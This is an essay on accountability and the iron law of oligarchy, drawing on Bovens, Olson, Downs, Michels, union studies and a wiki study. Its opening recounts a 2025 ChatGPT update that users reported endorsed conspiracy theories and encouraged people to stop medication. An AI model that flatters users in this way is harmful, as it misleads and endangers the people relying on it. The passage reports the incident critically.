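# Can members or customers hold concentrated organisational power to account?

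## What does it mean to hold an organisation to account?

A few people usually run a large organisation, and many more depend on what it does. Managers run companies that shareholders own, officials spend union members' dues, and ministers govern citizens. Customers arrange their work and habits around products they did not help design. Political scientists define accountability as a relation in which the powerful must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. People have long asked how far the many can hold the few to account in parties, states and firms. The same question now applies to the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

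One of those companies, OpenAI, supplied a small example in April 2025, when it quietly changed GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. As Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, users soon complained online that the new version was annoying and buggy and, more seriously, that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But users had no say in the change beforehand and no formal system for reporting the harm. They got the company's attention because many of them posted about the same problem at once. Dai and colleagues point out that this route favours faults that make good posts. A less dramatic failure that hurt a small group of users might have gone unnoticed.

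### A test for accountability

Whether those users held OpenAI to account depends on how strictly one defines accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it quite strictly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he describes it as a relationship between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

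Scholars disagree about that last condition, the possibility of sanctions, and some think that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens insists on it because without a possible sanction, an account is only information that someone chose to provide. A minister whom parliament could dismiss is therefore accountable even if parliament never does so. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often secure redress without any formal power to punish. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

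Much of what is called accountability fails this test. Organisations consult people before making a decision but account for it afterwards, and those consulted may have no means of objecting if they are ignored. Publishing information is at most a precondition for accountability, since nobody in particular has to read it. Influence is broader than accountability, because a large customer or a lobbyist may change what an organisation does without anyone having to justify anything. Trusting leaders is also different from holding them to account. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue, which conscientious officials have, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call officials to answer. People may be right to trust a leader who has the virtue, but they need the mechanism in case a leader turns out to lack it.

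By this standard, the ChatGPT users had little more than influence. They could impose some consequences by no longer paying, but they had no forum in which to question the company and no standing to demand a justification. Bovens has a similar doubt about public agencies that set up panels and publish reports for their clients, because the clients often lack the power to judge and punish the agencies.

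### Members, customers, employees and citizens

What people can do to an organisation depends on what it needs from them. A member has a formal say in the organisation, such as a vote for its leaders, and can withhold that vote. Shareholders are members of a company in this sense. Employees can withhold their labour, but they are members only if they also own shares. A customer uses or buys what the organisation supplies and can withhold money, but has no formal say in how the organisation is run. Citizens are members of a state and can withhold their votes. They can also refuse to obey its laws, though they usually suffer heavily for it.

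One person may hold several of these positions at once. An engineer at a software firm might own some of its shares, use its products at home and vote in the country that regulates it. Each position gives its holder a different way to threaten the organisation. Some threats involve leaving and others involve staying to argue, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice.

### Kinds of accountability

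Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, sort the possible threats into seven mechanisms, according to who makes the threat and what the powerful stand to lose. They leave out elections because they write about international affairs, where there is no world electorate. The table below adds elections to their list.

| Kind | Who judges | What the powerful may lose | Example |
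|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral | Voters or other members | Office | A general election or a union ballot |
| Supervisory | Bodies that oversee the organisation | Freedom to act, or office | States' control of the World Bank through its executive board |
| Hierarchical | Superiors | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | Governments that withhold UN dues |
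| Legal | Courts | Anything from some authority to personal liberty | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital and sales | Shoppers who avoid goods from sweatshops |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation | A marine certification body's check on Greenpeace's claims about Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and self-esteem | Damage to a state's standing when it acts alone |

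In hierarchical accountability, leaders hold their subordinates to account, so it does little to restrain whoever is at the top. Market accountability fits Bovens' definition badly, because a customer who silently switches brands imposes a consequence without hearing an explanation, and the firm may have to guess why she left. Grant and Keohane still count it as accountability, which seems reasonable as long as one remembers that the explanation is missing.

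The list also leaves open who should be the judge. Grant and Keohane describe a delegation model, in which leaders answer to the people who entrusted them with power, and a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. These two groups are roughly the same in a national election but differ at the World Bank, which lends to poor countries. The governments that fund the Bank control its board, and Grant and Keohane observe that senior officials who badly antagonise the United States, as the Bank's chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did, have to resign. A farmer whose land lies in the path of a Bank-funded dam has no comparable power over the Bank. Keohane (2006) concludes in *Accountability in World Politics* that people who call institutions "unaccountable" are often objecting that the institutions answer to the wrong people.

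In a company, the chief executive answers to the board and the board answers to the shareholders, while customers, neighbours and the general public are outside that chain. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders. So giving shareholders more power over managers would not necessarily help outsiders, and could leave them worse off.

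### Why large groups often fail to act

People who have the right to impose consequences may not use it. One reason is the collective action problem. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. When a benefit goes to everyone in a group regardless of who worked for it, each person does best by letting the others do the work. If the group is large, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so a rational, self-interested member contributes nothing, even when all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it.

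Olson's example is a company with thousands of shareholders. They have the legal power to dismiss the managers, and if the managers are enriching themselves, they have a shared reason to do it. Some invented figures show why they mostly don't. Suppose replacing the managers would be worth $100 million to the shareholders together, and a campaign to do it would cost $200,000. A shareholder with 0.01% of the stock would receive $10,000 of the benefit, so she would lose $190,000 by paying for the campaign even if it were certain to succeed. A shareholder with 5% would receive $5 million, so the campaign would be worth paying for if it had more than a 4% chance of success. Olson therefore expects managers to be subordinate to the owners where a few people own the company, and largely autonomous where ownership is scattered. He adds that most attempts to overthrow a management come from people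 who want to take over the job themselves.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explains this by selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. He argues, for instance, that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

Ostrom notes that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that baldly, it goes too far. The sociologist Pamela Oliver and her co-author objected that it conflicts with empirical research, and that a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute. Much depends on how many contributors a task needs. If a thousand determined people can run an effective campaign, a group of a million is more likely to contain them than a group of five thousand, even if nearly everyone in both groups does nothing. Olson himself thought his theory was not particularly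 useful for religious and philanthropic bodies, whose supporters often want something other than their own advantage. The problem is therefore probably worst where the harm to each person is small and few people feel strongly about it.

### Why members often do not know enough to judge

The economist Anthony Downs identified a related difficulty. Voters have to know what a government did before they can punish it, and finding out takes time and sometimes money. Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) argues that one vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", so a citizen who studies the issues carefully gets the same government as one who doesn't. Good government depends on a well-informed electorate, but no individual can bring that about, so each has a motive not to study the issues. Downs called this rational ignorance. An OpenStax textbook chapter, *Voter Participation and Costs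 of Elections*, applies similar reasoning to voting itself, saying that people will not bother to vote if it is too burdensome or their vote seems unlikely to decide anything.

Voters' ignorance gives some people more influence than others. Downs argues in *Economic Theory of Political Action* that equal votes would give equal influence if the electorate were perfectly informed. When information takes time or money to get, anyone who can pay to supply it can sway more votes than their own. They will naturally supply the facts that suit them, which they can do without lying. Voters can save effort by judging a party on its general ideology instead of its record on every issue, which helps as long as the ideology is a fair guide to what the party does.

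Downs's argument applies easily to shareholders and union members, but less neatly to customers. Someone comparing two laptops gets the one she picks, so she has good reason to find out which is better. She has much less reason to find out how the manufacturer treats its suppliers, because her purchase alone will not change that.

### When the threat of a sanction deters

Accountability operates after the fact, but Grant and Keohane note that leaders who expect a sanction may behave better in the first place. Economists ask how likely and how severe a punishment must be to deter criminals, and the same question applies to leaders. FindLaw describes a model, going back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, in which an offender compares what he already has with the average result of offending, given the chance of punishment.

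Let G be what a leader gains from some misconduct, L the loss if a sanction follows, and p the chance that it does. On average the misconduct is worth G minus p × L. A leader who goes by the average will therefore refrain when

**p × L > G**

In FindLaw's version, an offender who is caught forfeits the gain and also pays a penalty. The condition stays the same if L includes the forfeited gain.

For a leader facing a large group, p is the product of several chances. People have to learn of the misconduct, enough of them have to act on it, and their action has to harm the leader personally. Suppose the head of a firm hides a product fault. There is a 0.5 chance that customers find out, a 0.2 chance that enough of them act if they do, and a 0.5 chance that the head of the firm suffers for it if enough act. Then p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the loss has to exceed 20 times the gain to deter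 the leader. Someone who stood to make $1 million would have to fear losing more than $20 million.

Each chance here assumes that the link before it holds. The 0.2 is the chance that enough customers act once they know. If it already allowed for customers never finding out, multiplying it by 0.5 would count that possibility twice.

Rational ignorance weakens the first link, and the collective action problem weakens the second. The third is weak because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that outsiders struggle to say who was responsible. Courts often respond by penalising the organisation as a whole, but shareholders or taxpayers may bear the cost while the leader keeps their job and what they gained.

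In the example, perfect disclosure would raise the first chance from 0.5 to 1 but p only to 0.1, so the loss would still have to exceed ten times the gain. If customers acted every time they found out, p would rise to 0.25 and the multiple would fall to four. Having several forums also helps. If five forums each had a one-in-ten chance of removing the leader once the misconduct was public, and acted independently, at least one would succeed about 41% of the time. That would make p roughly 0.2 and the multiple about five. In practice, investors, courts and boards watch one another, so the figure could be higher or lower.

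This simplification is useful for comparing organisations but not for measuring any of them, because nobody knows these chances to one decimal place. Leaders misjudge them, care about their reputations for non-financial reasons, and sometimes sincerely believe that what others call misconduct is right. L is also limited. A leader can lose a post, a fortune, a good reputation and perhaps some years of liberty, but if they stand to gain lasting control of a powerful organisation, they may have nothing 20 times as valuable to lose.

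Leaders can also influence p. Keohane observes that much of the information needed to hold an organisation to account has to come from the organisation itself, and that organisations habitually hide it. Leaders can often change the rules for their own removal too, which is one reason the sociologist Robert Michels expected every large organisation, however democratic its constitution, to end up ruled by a few.

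## Why did Michels think organisations end up ruled by a few?

Michels formed this view partly through his experience in a political party. He was a German sociologist and protégé of Max Weber who belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). His book on parties appeared in German in 1911 and in English, translated from the Italian edition, as Michels's *Political parties* (1915). It set out the iron law of oligarchy, his claim that a small, lasting group of leaders comes to rule every large organisation.

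### A party of equals

The SPD was the largest and richest socialist party in the world, with about a million members, and in 1912 it won a third of the national vote. It promised to govern Germany democratically and said it already governed itself that way. This made it a more attractive case for Michels than a conservative party, where rule by a few notables would have surprised nobody. He reasoned that if a ruling few emerged even among revolutionaries who believed in equality, the tendency must exist in every organisation that pursues definite ends.

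The SPD was a hard test only because its beliefs should have protected it from oligarchy, though, while its structure made oligarchy more likely. Michels thought that the party's exceptionally solid organisation had taken its conservative tendencies to an extreme, and that German workers were unusually willing to follow orders. Generalising from such a party to looser ones is risky. Drochon adds in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that Michels saw the SPD as the future of all socialist parties and so neglected the others. Michels's first-hand experience was also narrow. He was active in Marburg, where many of the members were printing workers who deferred to university men like him, whereas factory workers in Berlin were more defiant.

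### From delegates to officials

Michels starts from the weakness of individual workers, who can do little against an employer unless they combine. In *Oligarchy*, a long set of extracts from the book, he calls organisation "the weapon of the weak in their struggle with the strong". He does not blame workers for organising, because they cannot win without it, but he argues that they will later lose control as a result.

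Thousands of people cannot run an organisation by meeting and talking. Michels observed that ten thousand members could not all meet in one hall as often as party business required, and that no speaker could make himself heard by them all. Microphones and video calls have since solved those two problems, but there still isn't time for everyone to speak. If ten thousand members spoke for one minute each, the meeting would last almost seven days without a break, so members appoint delegates.

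At first, organisations allow their delegates very little freedom. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office. He also needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate wages with employers. Members could inspect the accounts whenever they liked, partly to prevent mistrust and partly so that they would learn bookkeeping and be able to take over the leadership. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

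Michels thought that arrangements like these could work only on a very small scale. As an organisation grows, its representatives need to know some law and economics and to speak well in public, and members no longer want to leave the choice of representatives to chance. The early SPD's local agents had kept their ordinary jobs and lived like their workmates, but by Michels' time salaried officials had replaced most of them. From 1906 the party ran a school in Berlin to train more officials. It paid the instructors, and local branches supported the families of students who gave up their wages to attend. Of 141 students whom Michels counted, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to return to manual work. He concluded that such schools were unintentionally creating an elite within the working class and widening the gap between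 leaders and members.

The Berlin school could also have made it easier for members to dismiss officials, because it trained other people who could do their jobs. Michels says that some of those who had to return to manual work after training resented the party for it. They seem like natural leaders of an opposition, but they would have had to overcome the advantages of the people already in office.

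### How leaders keep their posts

Drochon lists three such advantages. Leaders know more about the organisation's affairs than anyone else. They run its newspapers and can travel at its expense to put their case. They also get a lot of practice at making speeches, writing articles and managing meetings.

Michels gives examples of how leaders used their position. The SPD banned its members from writing for the capitalist press, and told them to avoid even socialist periodicals that the party executive did not control. In some local branches, the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress. When young socialists started their own movement, the older leaders at first distrusted it and then took charge of it. They set up a central committee with four members from the party executive, four from the trade unions and only four from the young socialists.

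Leaders could also put pressure on members by resigning or threatening to resign. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules. The president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the association to protect him from such friction or do without him, and it expelled the member. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats because they disagreed with the party's rank and file about a general strike. They appealed to the voters, who re-elected 21 of them.

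These threats work because members also lose something when a leader goes. They have to find a successor with comparable experience, and the party's reputation may suffer. Michels says that after a similar dispute in Italy in 1904, socialist voters forgave their deputies to avoid the expense of another election and the risk of losing seats. He considered indispensability the leader's main source of power. In the deterrence condition, it lowers the chance of a sanction, because members cannot punish the leader without harming their own cause.

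Secure, salaried posts also weakened the opposition. Talented workers wanted these posts, so the people best able to lead a revolt tended to join the bureaucracy instead.

Michels thought most members did not object to being ruled by a few. He pictured a party as a series of shrinking layers, with its voters at the bottom. Above them were the enrolled members, who might number a tenth of the voters or as few as a thirtieth. Fewer still went to meetings regularly, and above them came the officials and an executive of half a dozen or so. He thought most people were glad that somebody else would do the work. They were also grateful to veterans of the movement and revered good orators.

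Michels blamed much of this passivity on the "incurable incompetence" of the mass. Downs's rational ignorance is a kinder explanation and probably a better one, since it applies even to members who could understand the party's accounts. Incompetent members would need more education, but if members are capable and have no reason to pay attention, it would help more to put decisions in smaller groups, where each vote counts for more.

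### When the organisation becomes the aim

Michels thought that leaders who are secure in their posts gradually come to put the organisation's survival, or their own position, before the aims its members joined for. Social scientists call this goal displacement. A factory worker who becomes a party official depends on the party for his living, no longer shares his old workmates' way of life, and gives his children a middle-class upbringing. According to Drochon, Michels believed that such leaders usually had good intentions. They saw the party's survival as essential to the cause, so they avoided anything that might endanger it, including the revolution the party was supposed to bring about.

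In the chapter he added for English readers, Michels used this idea to explain why Europe's socialist parties had not opposed the First World War, even though their principles seemed to require them to. He argued that the parties depended for their existence on the nation states they worked within, so they could not resist when those states went to war.

Weber had already raised objections in December 1910, in a letter thanking Michels for an advance copy. He pointed out that power is not always conservative, since the Jacobins had used it for revolution. He also questioned whether the interests of leaders and members had to conflict. Michels had taken from Marxism the belief that workers were revolutionary, so he treated every compromise by their leaders as a betrayal. Drochon reports that the rank and file wanted better living conditions more than revolution. If so, leaders who quietly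 gave up on revolution were doing what their members wanted.

That is a serious problem for this step of the argument, because an organisation can change its aims when its leaders have become comfortable, but also when its members have changed their minds or never held the official aims. Establishing goal displacement therefore requires separate evidence of what the members wanted. Michels would likewise have to show that the members opposed the war.

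### The remedies Michels considered

Michels examined several remedies that socialists and others had proposed, including letting members decide questions by referendum. Drochon quotes him as blaming the failure of attempts at this inside parties on the "incompetence of the masses and lack of time". Somebody also has to word the question, and Michels describes parliamentarians' skill at wording questions ambiguously when they needed a hostile meeting to vote their way.

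Another proposal was that leaders should give up middle-class comforts and live as their members did. This might help them stay sympathetic to the members. But Michels thought the main cause of oligarchy was that organisations cannot do without expert leaders, and living frugally does not make an expert easier to replace.

The syndicalists hoped to avoid the problem by relying on unions and strikes instead of parties and parliaments. Michels had some sympathy with them and wrote regularly for their French and Italian journals. But unions need officials too, and he doubted that workers often acted without them. In 1905 miners in the Ruhr went on strike against the wishes of their union leaders, and most observers saw the strike as a spontaneous revolt. Michels replied that the leaders had spent months threatening the mine owners with a strike, so the miners naturally assumed they had their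 leaders' approval.

Anarchists went furthest, by rejecting fixed organisation altogether. Michels agreed that this left them without regular leaders, but it also left them with almost no political influence. He thought that whenever they did organise, they went against their own principles and the same tendencies appeared. He was equally doubtful about decentralisation, which he thought replaced one large oligarchy with several small ones, each just as powerful in its own area. If members passed laws to restrain their leaders, he expected those laws to weaken while the leaders were still powerful.

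Some of these replies are better than others. Ten small oligarchies may suit members much better than one large one, especially if people can compare them and move to the best. A referendum on whether to merge with another union is far less demanding for members than one on each week's business. Michels gives good reasons to think that no remedy will abolish leadership, but a remedy can still make leaders easier to control.

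By the end of the book he partly accepts this. He argues that education makes people better able to criticise and control their leaders, and that the labour movement produces some independent-minded people who question every authority, including its own. He retells a fable in which a dying peasant tells his sons that treasure is buried in the field. They dig everywhere and find none, but the digging improves the soil and they become fairly prosperous. Likewise, he says, people who search for democracy will never find it, but the search does them good. He concludes that democracy, for all its faults, is the least of evils.

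### Democracy as a contest between elites

Drochon thinks that commentators have neglected these last pages. He finds in them a "dynamic" theory of democracy, in which democracy is the continual challenge to whoever is in charge, and no set of institutions ever completes it. Michels compares the process to waves breaking on the same shoal. Challengers attack the old leaders in the name of democracy, win some power, merge with the old leaders and are then attacked in their turn. The challenge can still achieve something. Drochon notes that the SPD won welfare benefits for its members, although it never brought about its revolution.

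Drochon also credits Michels with the idea that competing parties restrain one another. He bases this on two "regulative principles" near the end of the book. The first is a tendency towards criticism and control, and the second is a "counter-tendency" towards ever more complex parties, "increasingly based on the competence of the few". Drochon takes the second to mean that the parties will balance each other. The wording does not fit that reading well, because a counter-tendency towards reliance on a competent few seems more likely to work against criticism and control than to support them.

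Other parts of the book support Drochon's view better. Michels says that leaders are in serious danger mainly when a rival group is about to displace them, and that they pay close attention to members' opinions to keep such rivals out. Members may therefore have some influence even if they never govern. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, similarly argued against Michels that a country with competing parties need not be an oligarchy, even if every party is one. How much competition helps members depends on how real it is. Michels expected old elites to absorb their challengers more often than they lost to them, and a challenger who hopes to join the leadership has less reason to expose it.

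Michels later dropped much of this. Drochon reports that the German edition of 1925 omits the two principles and greatly shortens the fable. By then Michels was moving towards fascism, and he later supported Mussolini. His politics do not make his account of delegation false, and the 1915 edition defends democracy against aristocracy. But a weakness in the argument may have made his move to fascism easier. Michels judged organisations by Rousseau's ideal, in which the people rule directly and no one can represent them. A party that elects its leaders every two years and a party with a leader for life both fall short of that ideal, so someone who judges only by it can miss how much members lose when they can no longer vote a leader out.

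### Is it a law?

The early steps of the argument are hard to avoid. Large groups have to delegate much of their business, and people who do a job full time generally know more about it than people who don't. The later steps depend much more on circumstances. Whether officials become irremovable depends on whether anyone else has the skills to replace them, whether members can get information from a source the leaders don't control, and whether rivals are free to organise. In a party founded by a few intellectuals or one charismatic leader, such as Lassalle, a growing bureaucracy may bring more people into decisions. Jacobin accepts that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties, and this more modest claim seems safe.

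Leaders who never lose a vote may still be accountable in Bovens' sense, as long as their members could remove them. The Italian voters who re-elected 21 deputies in 1906 may have felt they had no alternative, or they may have agreed with the deputies about the strike. Weber made a similar point about his shoemaker, who has power over Weber because he knows how to make boots, while Weber has power over him because he pays for them. Party members likewise pay dues and vote, even if they know less than their officials.

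The sociologist Darcy Leach objects that people have argued about the iron law for decades without agreeing on what an oligarchy is. In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), she warns against treating bureaucracy as proof of oligarchy. She reserves the word for a minority whose power is entrenched and illegitimate, and who generally get their way even when the majority disagrees. On this definition, a popular leader who has served for 20 years need not be an oligarch, and a collective with no officials could be an oligarchy if the same few friends always got their way.

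Without a definition of that kind, it is hard to say what would refute Michels's law, because he had an explanation for every outcome. If members revolt and fail, he takes it as evidence that leaders are strong. If the leaders give way, he says they are only pretending to submit. If members replace them, he says the new leaders will form the next oligarchy. When the Ruhr miners went on strike without their leaders' support, he said the miners had misunderstood their leaders.

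In *Why Michels' 'Iron Law of Oligarchy' Is Not an Iron Law* (2019), Thomas Diefenbach, who studies organisations, accepts that democratic organisations can become oligarchies but denies that they must, arguing that suitable rules and practices can prevent it. This is a strong objection to the best-known version of Michels' claim, "Who says organization, says oligarchy". But as Drochon points out, Michels was more cautious in the original German, writing only that whoever says organisation says a tendency to oligarchy.

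A handful of exceptions would not refute a tendency towards rule by a few, but researchers can still ask how strong the tendency is and what weakens it. The best evidence would come from organisations where leaders and members clearly wanted different things and someone recorded which side got its way. Since Michels wrote, researchers have looked for exceptions in a printers' union and for the tendency itself in wikis.

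## What happens in organisations whose members can vote?

The printers belonged to the International Typographical Union (ITU). The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset first wrote about them in a course paper in 1943. Lipset (1988) recalls noticing, through his interest in socialist politics, that movements for equality and democracy often worked against both once they held any power. Michels offered the best explanation Lipset could find, but the ITU did not seem to fit it, because it was a large union that governed itself through an elaborate democratic system in which two parties competed for office.

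### Two parties in a printers' union

Lipset returned to the ITU in the early 1950s with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published *Union Democracy* in 1956. They surveyed ordinary members, the chairmen of printing shops and the leaders of both parties in the New York local (branch). The main sample had only 434 men. The researchers sampled shops instead of individuals to compare men with similar backgrounds who worked in different surroundings, such as a large shop and a small one. The size and consistency of the differences in these men's behaviour surprised Lipset.

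Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* summarises the book's explanation of the union's democracy. Unusual events in the union's history had led printers to regard open opposition as legitimate, and several rules helped the opposition to survive. Members could call referendums, so the officers did not fully control what came to a vote. Members also elected their leaders directly, whereas leaders chosen by delegates need to win over only a few people. Officers earned little more than working printers, so they had less financial reason to cling to office. Printers also worked odd hours and tended to befriend other printers, and they often talked about union politics when they met.

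These arrangements made it easier for members to overcome rational ignorance and the collective action problem. A printer who heard union news from his friends did not have to seek it out. The party out of office had its own reasons to look for and publicise the officers' mistakes, and dissatisfied members could vote for it without organising a revolt themselves.

Tolbert and Hiatt think it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed. AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, says that the researchers mostly compared two variables at a time, so they could not precisely weigh one cause against another. Comparing shops can show why some printers took more interest in union politics than others. But it cannot show whether the union would have stayed democratic without its referendum rules and two parties, because every shop had the same ones.

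Lipset and his colleagues did not expect their findings to give reformers much to copy, because they traced the union's democracy to a combination of its history, culture, rules and working conditions. Another union could adopt referendums, but it could not easily reproduce the printers' history or working hours. Strauss (1991), in a chapter that shares the book's title, *Union Democracy*, notes that the ITU failed on access for women and minorities. Members who control their leaders well may still use that control to exclude other people.

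### What counts as control?

Strauss, who studied industrial relations at Berkeley, compares several ways of deciding whether a union is democratic. One is to check whether its constitution lets members stand for office and speak freely. Most unions pass this test, but some that pass hold their meetings at inconvenient times or discriminate against dissenters when they assign jobs. Another is to count how many members vote and how often incumbents lose. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since officers may win every election because they are autocratic or because they do what members want. A third is to compare leaders' priorities with members'. By that test, a union that never held an election could count as democratic if its officers relied on opinion surveys.

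Strauss puts most weight on whether members can oppose their leaders without serious personal consequences. This seems the best of the tests for accountability, because it shows whether members could remove a leader if they wanted to. But it is hard to apply, because only the members know how much they fear reprisals.

He illustrates the point with semi-fictional union locals modelled on ones he had studied. One represents 3,000 workers at a manufacturing plant. Only about 3% of them, or 90 people, attend an average meeting, but incumbents often lose elections. Members of the opposition work in the same plant and can easily contact one another. Separate groups of officials handle grievances and the union's internal business, so nobody controls everything, and an elaborate contract protects individual workers from arbitrary treatment by both the union and management.

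Another of his locals has 700 construction workers scattered over a large area. More of them attend meetings, partly to see friends and partly because the union matters so much to their livelihoods. Yet their leader is in a stronger position than the officers at the plant, because a single business agent negotiates contracts, handles grievances, calls strikes and places people in jobs. A member who thinks of standing against him may well worry about getting his next job. Attendance at meetings is therefore weak evidence of whether members are in control.

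Strauss argues that a union local needs an active core of volunteers, who can restrain the leaders, form the beginnings of an opposition, and tell the leaders what the other members think. These volunteers can be a small minority, as in Oliver and her co-author's objection to Olson, so long as they are free to disagree with the leadership.

Strauss cites scholars who doubted that more control would be good for members. Some believed that factions divide a union when it needs unity against an employer, and others thought members had lost more through poor administration than through corruption or undemocratic practices. He replies that elected leaders are more likely to know what members want and that democracy makes it easier to remove inefficient ones. Both the harm from factions and the benefits of democracy seem plausible, and they might well differ between a union on strike and one choosing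 a pension scheme.

The state also influences how much control members have. Strauss says that the law in the United States, Britain and Australia protects, to varying degrees, members' rights to stand for office and express their views. The legal scholar Matthew Dimick is less sure that American law helps. In *Revitalizing Union Democracy*, he asks whether core doctrines of labour law obstruct democracy inside unions. People usually blame the iron law for the lack of such democracy. If Dimick is right, some of the oligarchy that researchers have found in American unions may be due to American law more than to the way organisations work in general.

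### Recovering an organisation's aims

Michels also expected leaders to change an organisation's purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity, mobilised thousands of volunteers to raise money for polio research. By the time researchers developed a vaccine in the 1950s, the charity had full-time staff and long-term contracts for its facilities, and it took up work on birth defects instead of closing down. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that most changes of this kind happen because leaders want to keep their organisations going. But volunteers who had worked together for years may have been just as keen to continue, and many probably thought the new cause was a good one.

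Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, studied American unions that began in the 1990s to recruit aggressively again and to use protest as a tactic. Scholars had long cited American unions as examples of conservative goal displacement. Officials spent most of their time negotiating contracts and handling existing members' grievances, while the movement shrank.

The two sociologists investigated 14 locals in northern California that belonged to three national unions, known as internationals. They interviewed 29 organisers and officials and drew on many other sources. To judge whether a local had changed, they looked at how many of its staff worked on recruitment, how it trained its members, and what tactics it used, such as forming alliances with community groups or campaigning publicly against a corporation.

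*What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (Voss 2013), a later summary, reports that about a third of the locals clearly changed. Each of these locals had been through a crisis that brought in new leaders. Each had hired at least half of its staff from outside the membership, and nearly all these recruits had worked in other social movements. The locals also received money and trained organisers from their internationals. Voss thinks all three conditions were necessary. She may be right, but only about five of the 14 locals changed, which is too few to rule out other routes.

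In some of these locals, members elected the new leaders. In many others, the international used the crisis to install them, sometimes by taking over the local's affairs under a trusteeship. Members often resisted the changes. They were used to having officials solve their problems at work and were reluctant to take part in civil disobedience or other unfamiliar activities. Staff resisted too, because they feared losing power or their jobs.

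These locals therefore escaped one part of the iron law without doing much to refute the other. They became more ambitious and active, but often because people above them had replaced their leaders. In Grant and Keohane's terms, supervisory or hierarchical accountability succeeded where electoral accountability had not been tried or had not led to change. It is also unclear whose aims the unions had recovered. Michels assumed that comfortable leaders held back radical members, but here some of the leaders were more radical than the members. Voss and Sherman interviewed organisers and officials, so they probably learned more about what those people wanted than about what the rank and file wanted.

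### Groups that refuse to delegate

Members could try to prevent oligarchy by never handing over power. Tolbert and Hiatt describe research that Joyce Rothschild-Whitt published in 1979 on organisations that their employees owned and ran collectively. In those that lasted, all members had to agree on every key decision. Members rotated jobs and taught one another specialist skills, so that nobody became indispensable. The groups kept differences in pay small, had few formal rules and chose new members who shared their values.

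This arrangement answers Michels directly, since he based his argument on the need to delegate. But it suits few organisations. Unanimity gives every member a veto, and Coleman, who co-wrote the printers' study, later pointed out that such an organisation can do nothing without everyone's consent. Choosing members with similar values makes agreement easier, but it also keeps out some of the people most likely to criticise the group. American social movements of the 1960s and early 1970s that tried to avoid hierarchy had similar difficulties, and some found that high participation severely limited what they could do together.

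A large organisation cannot ask everyone to agree on every decision, but it can use some of the other methods, such as rotating jobs and limiting the difference between what its leaders and members earn. The printers' union also had small pay differences. Two quite different kinds of organisation shared this feature, which is some reason to think it helps. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had also counted the organisations with small pay differences that became oligarchies anyway.

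### Administrators in 683 wikis

A wiki, a website that its readers can edit, seems an unlikely place to find an oligarchy. Ten thousand people can take part in a discussion without meeting in a hall, and in most wikis any contributor can edit the pages that set out the rules. Some contributors, called administrators, can also delete pages, stop people from editing them and block users. There is no limit on the number of administrators, and adding another costs nothing.

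In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested the iron law of oligarchy on wikis hosted by the company Wikia. The wikis covered subjects such as video games, television programmes and the city of Seattle. Shaw and Hill took the 1% of the site's 76,473 wikis with the most contributors and removed those with faulty data. This left 683 wikis, with about 33 million edits up to April 2010. The median wiki had 218 editors and seven administrators.

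They divided each wiki's history into weeks, which gave them 146,858 wiki-weeks to analyse, and tested three hypotheses about what happens as a wiki gains contributors. They expected it to become less likely to appoint new administrators. They expected existing administrators to do more of the editing on administrative pages, where contributors discuss rules and decide which articles to delete. And they expected administrators to reverse more edits by experienced contributors, which was their test of goal displacement. They counted people as experienced if at least five of their edits had survived and no more than a quarter had been reversed, to exclude spammers and vandals.

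The results went in the expected direction on all three measures. Each model compares weeks with the same level of activity, number of pages, number of administrators and age of wiki. The models use the logarithm of the number of accounts, so the results are easiest to describe in terms of what happens when that number doubles.

| Weekly measure in Shaw and Hill | Coefficient on log accounts | Change when accounts double |
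|---|---|---|
| Odds of adding an administrator | −0.210 | About 14% lower |
| Administrators' edits to administrative pages | 0.025 | About 1.7% higher |
| Administrators' reversals of experienced contributors' edits | 0.045 | About 3.2% higher |

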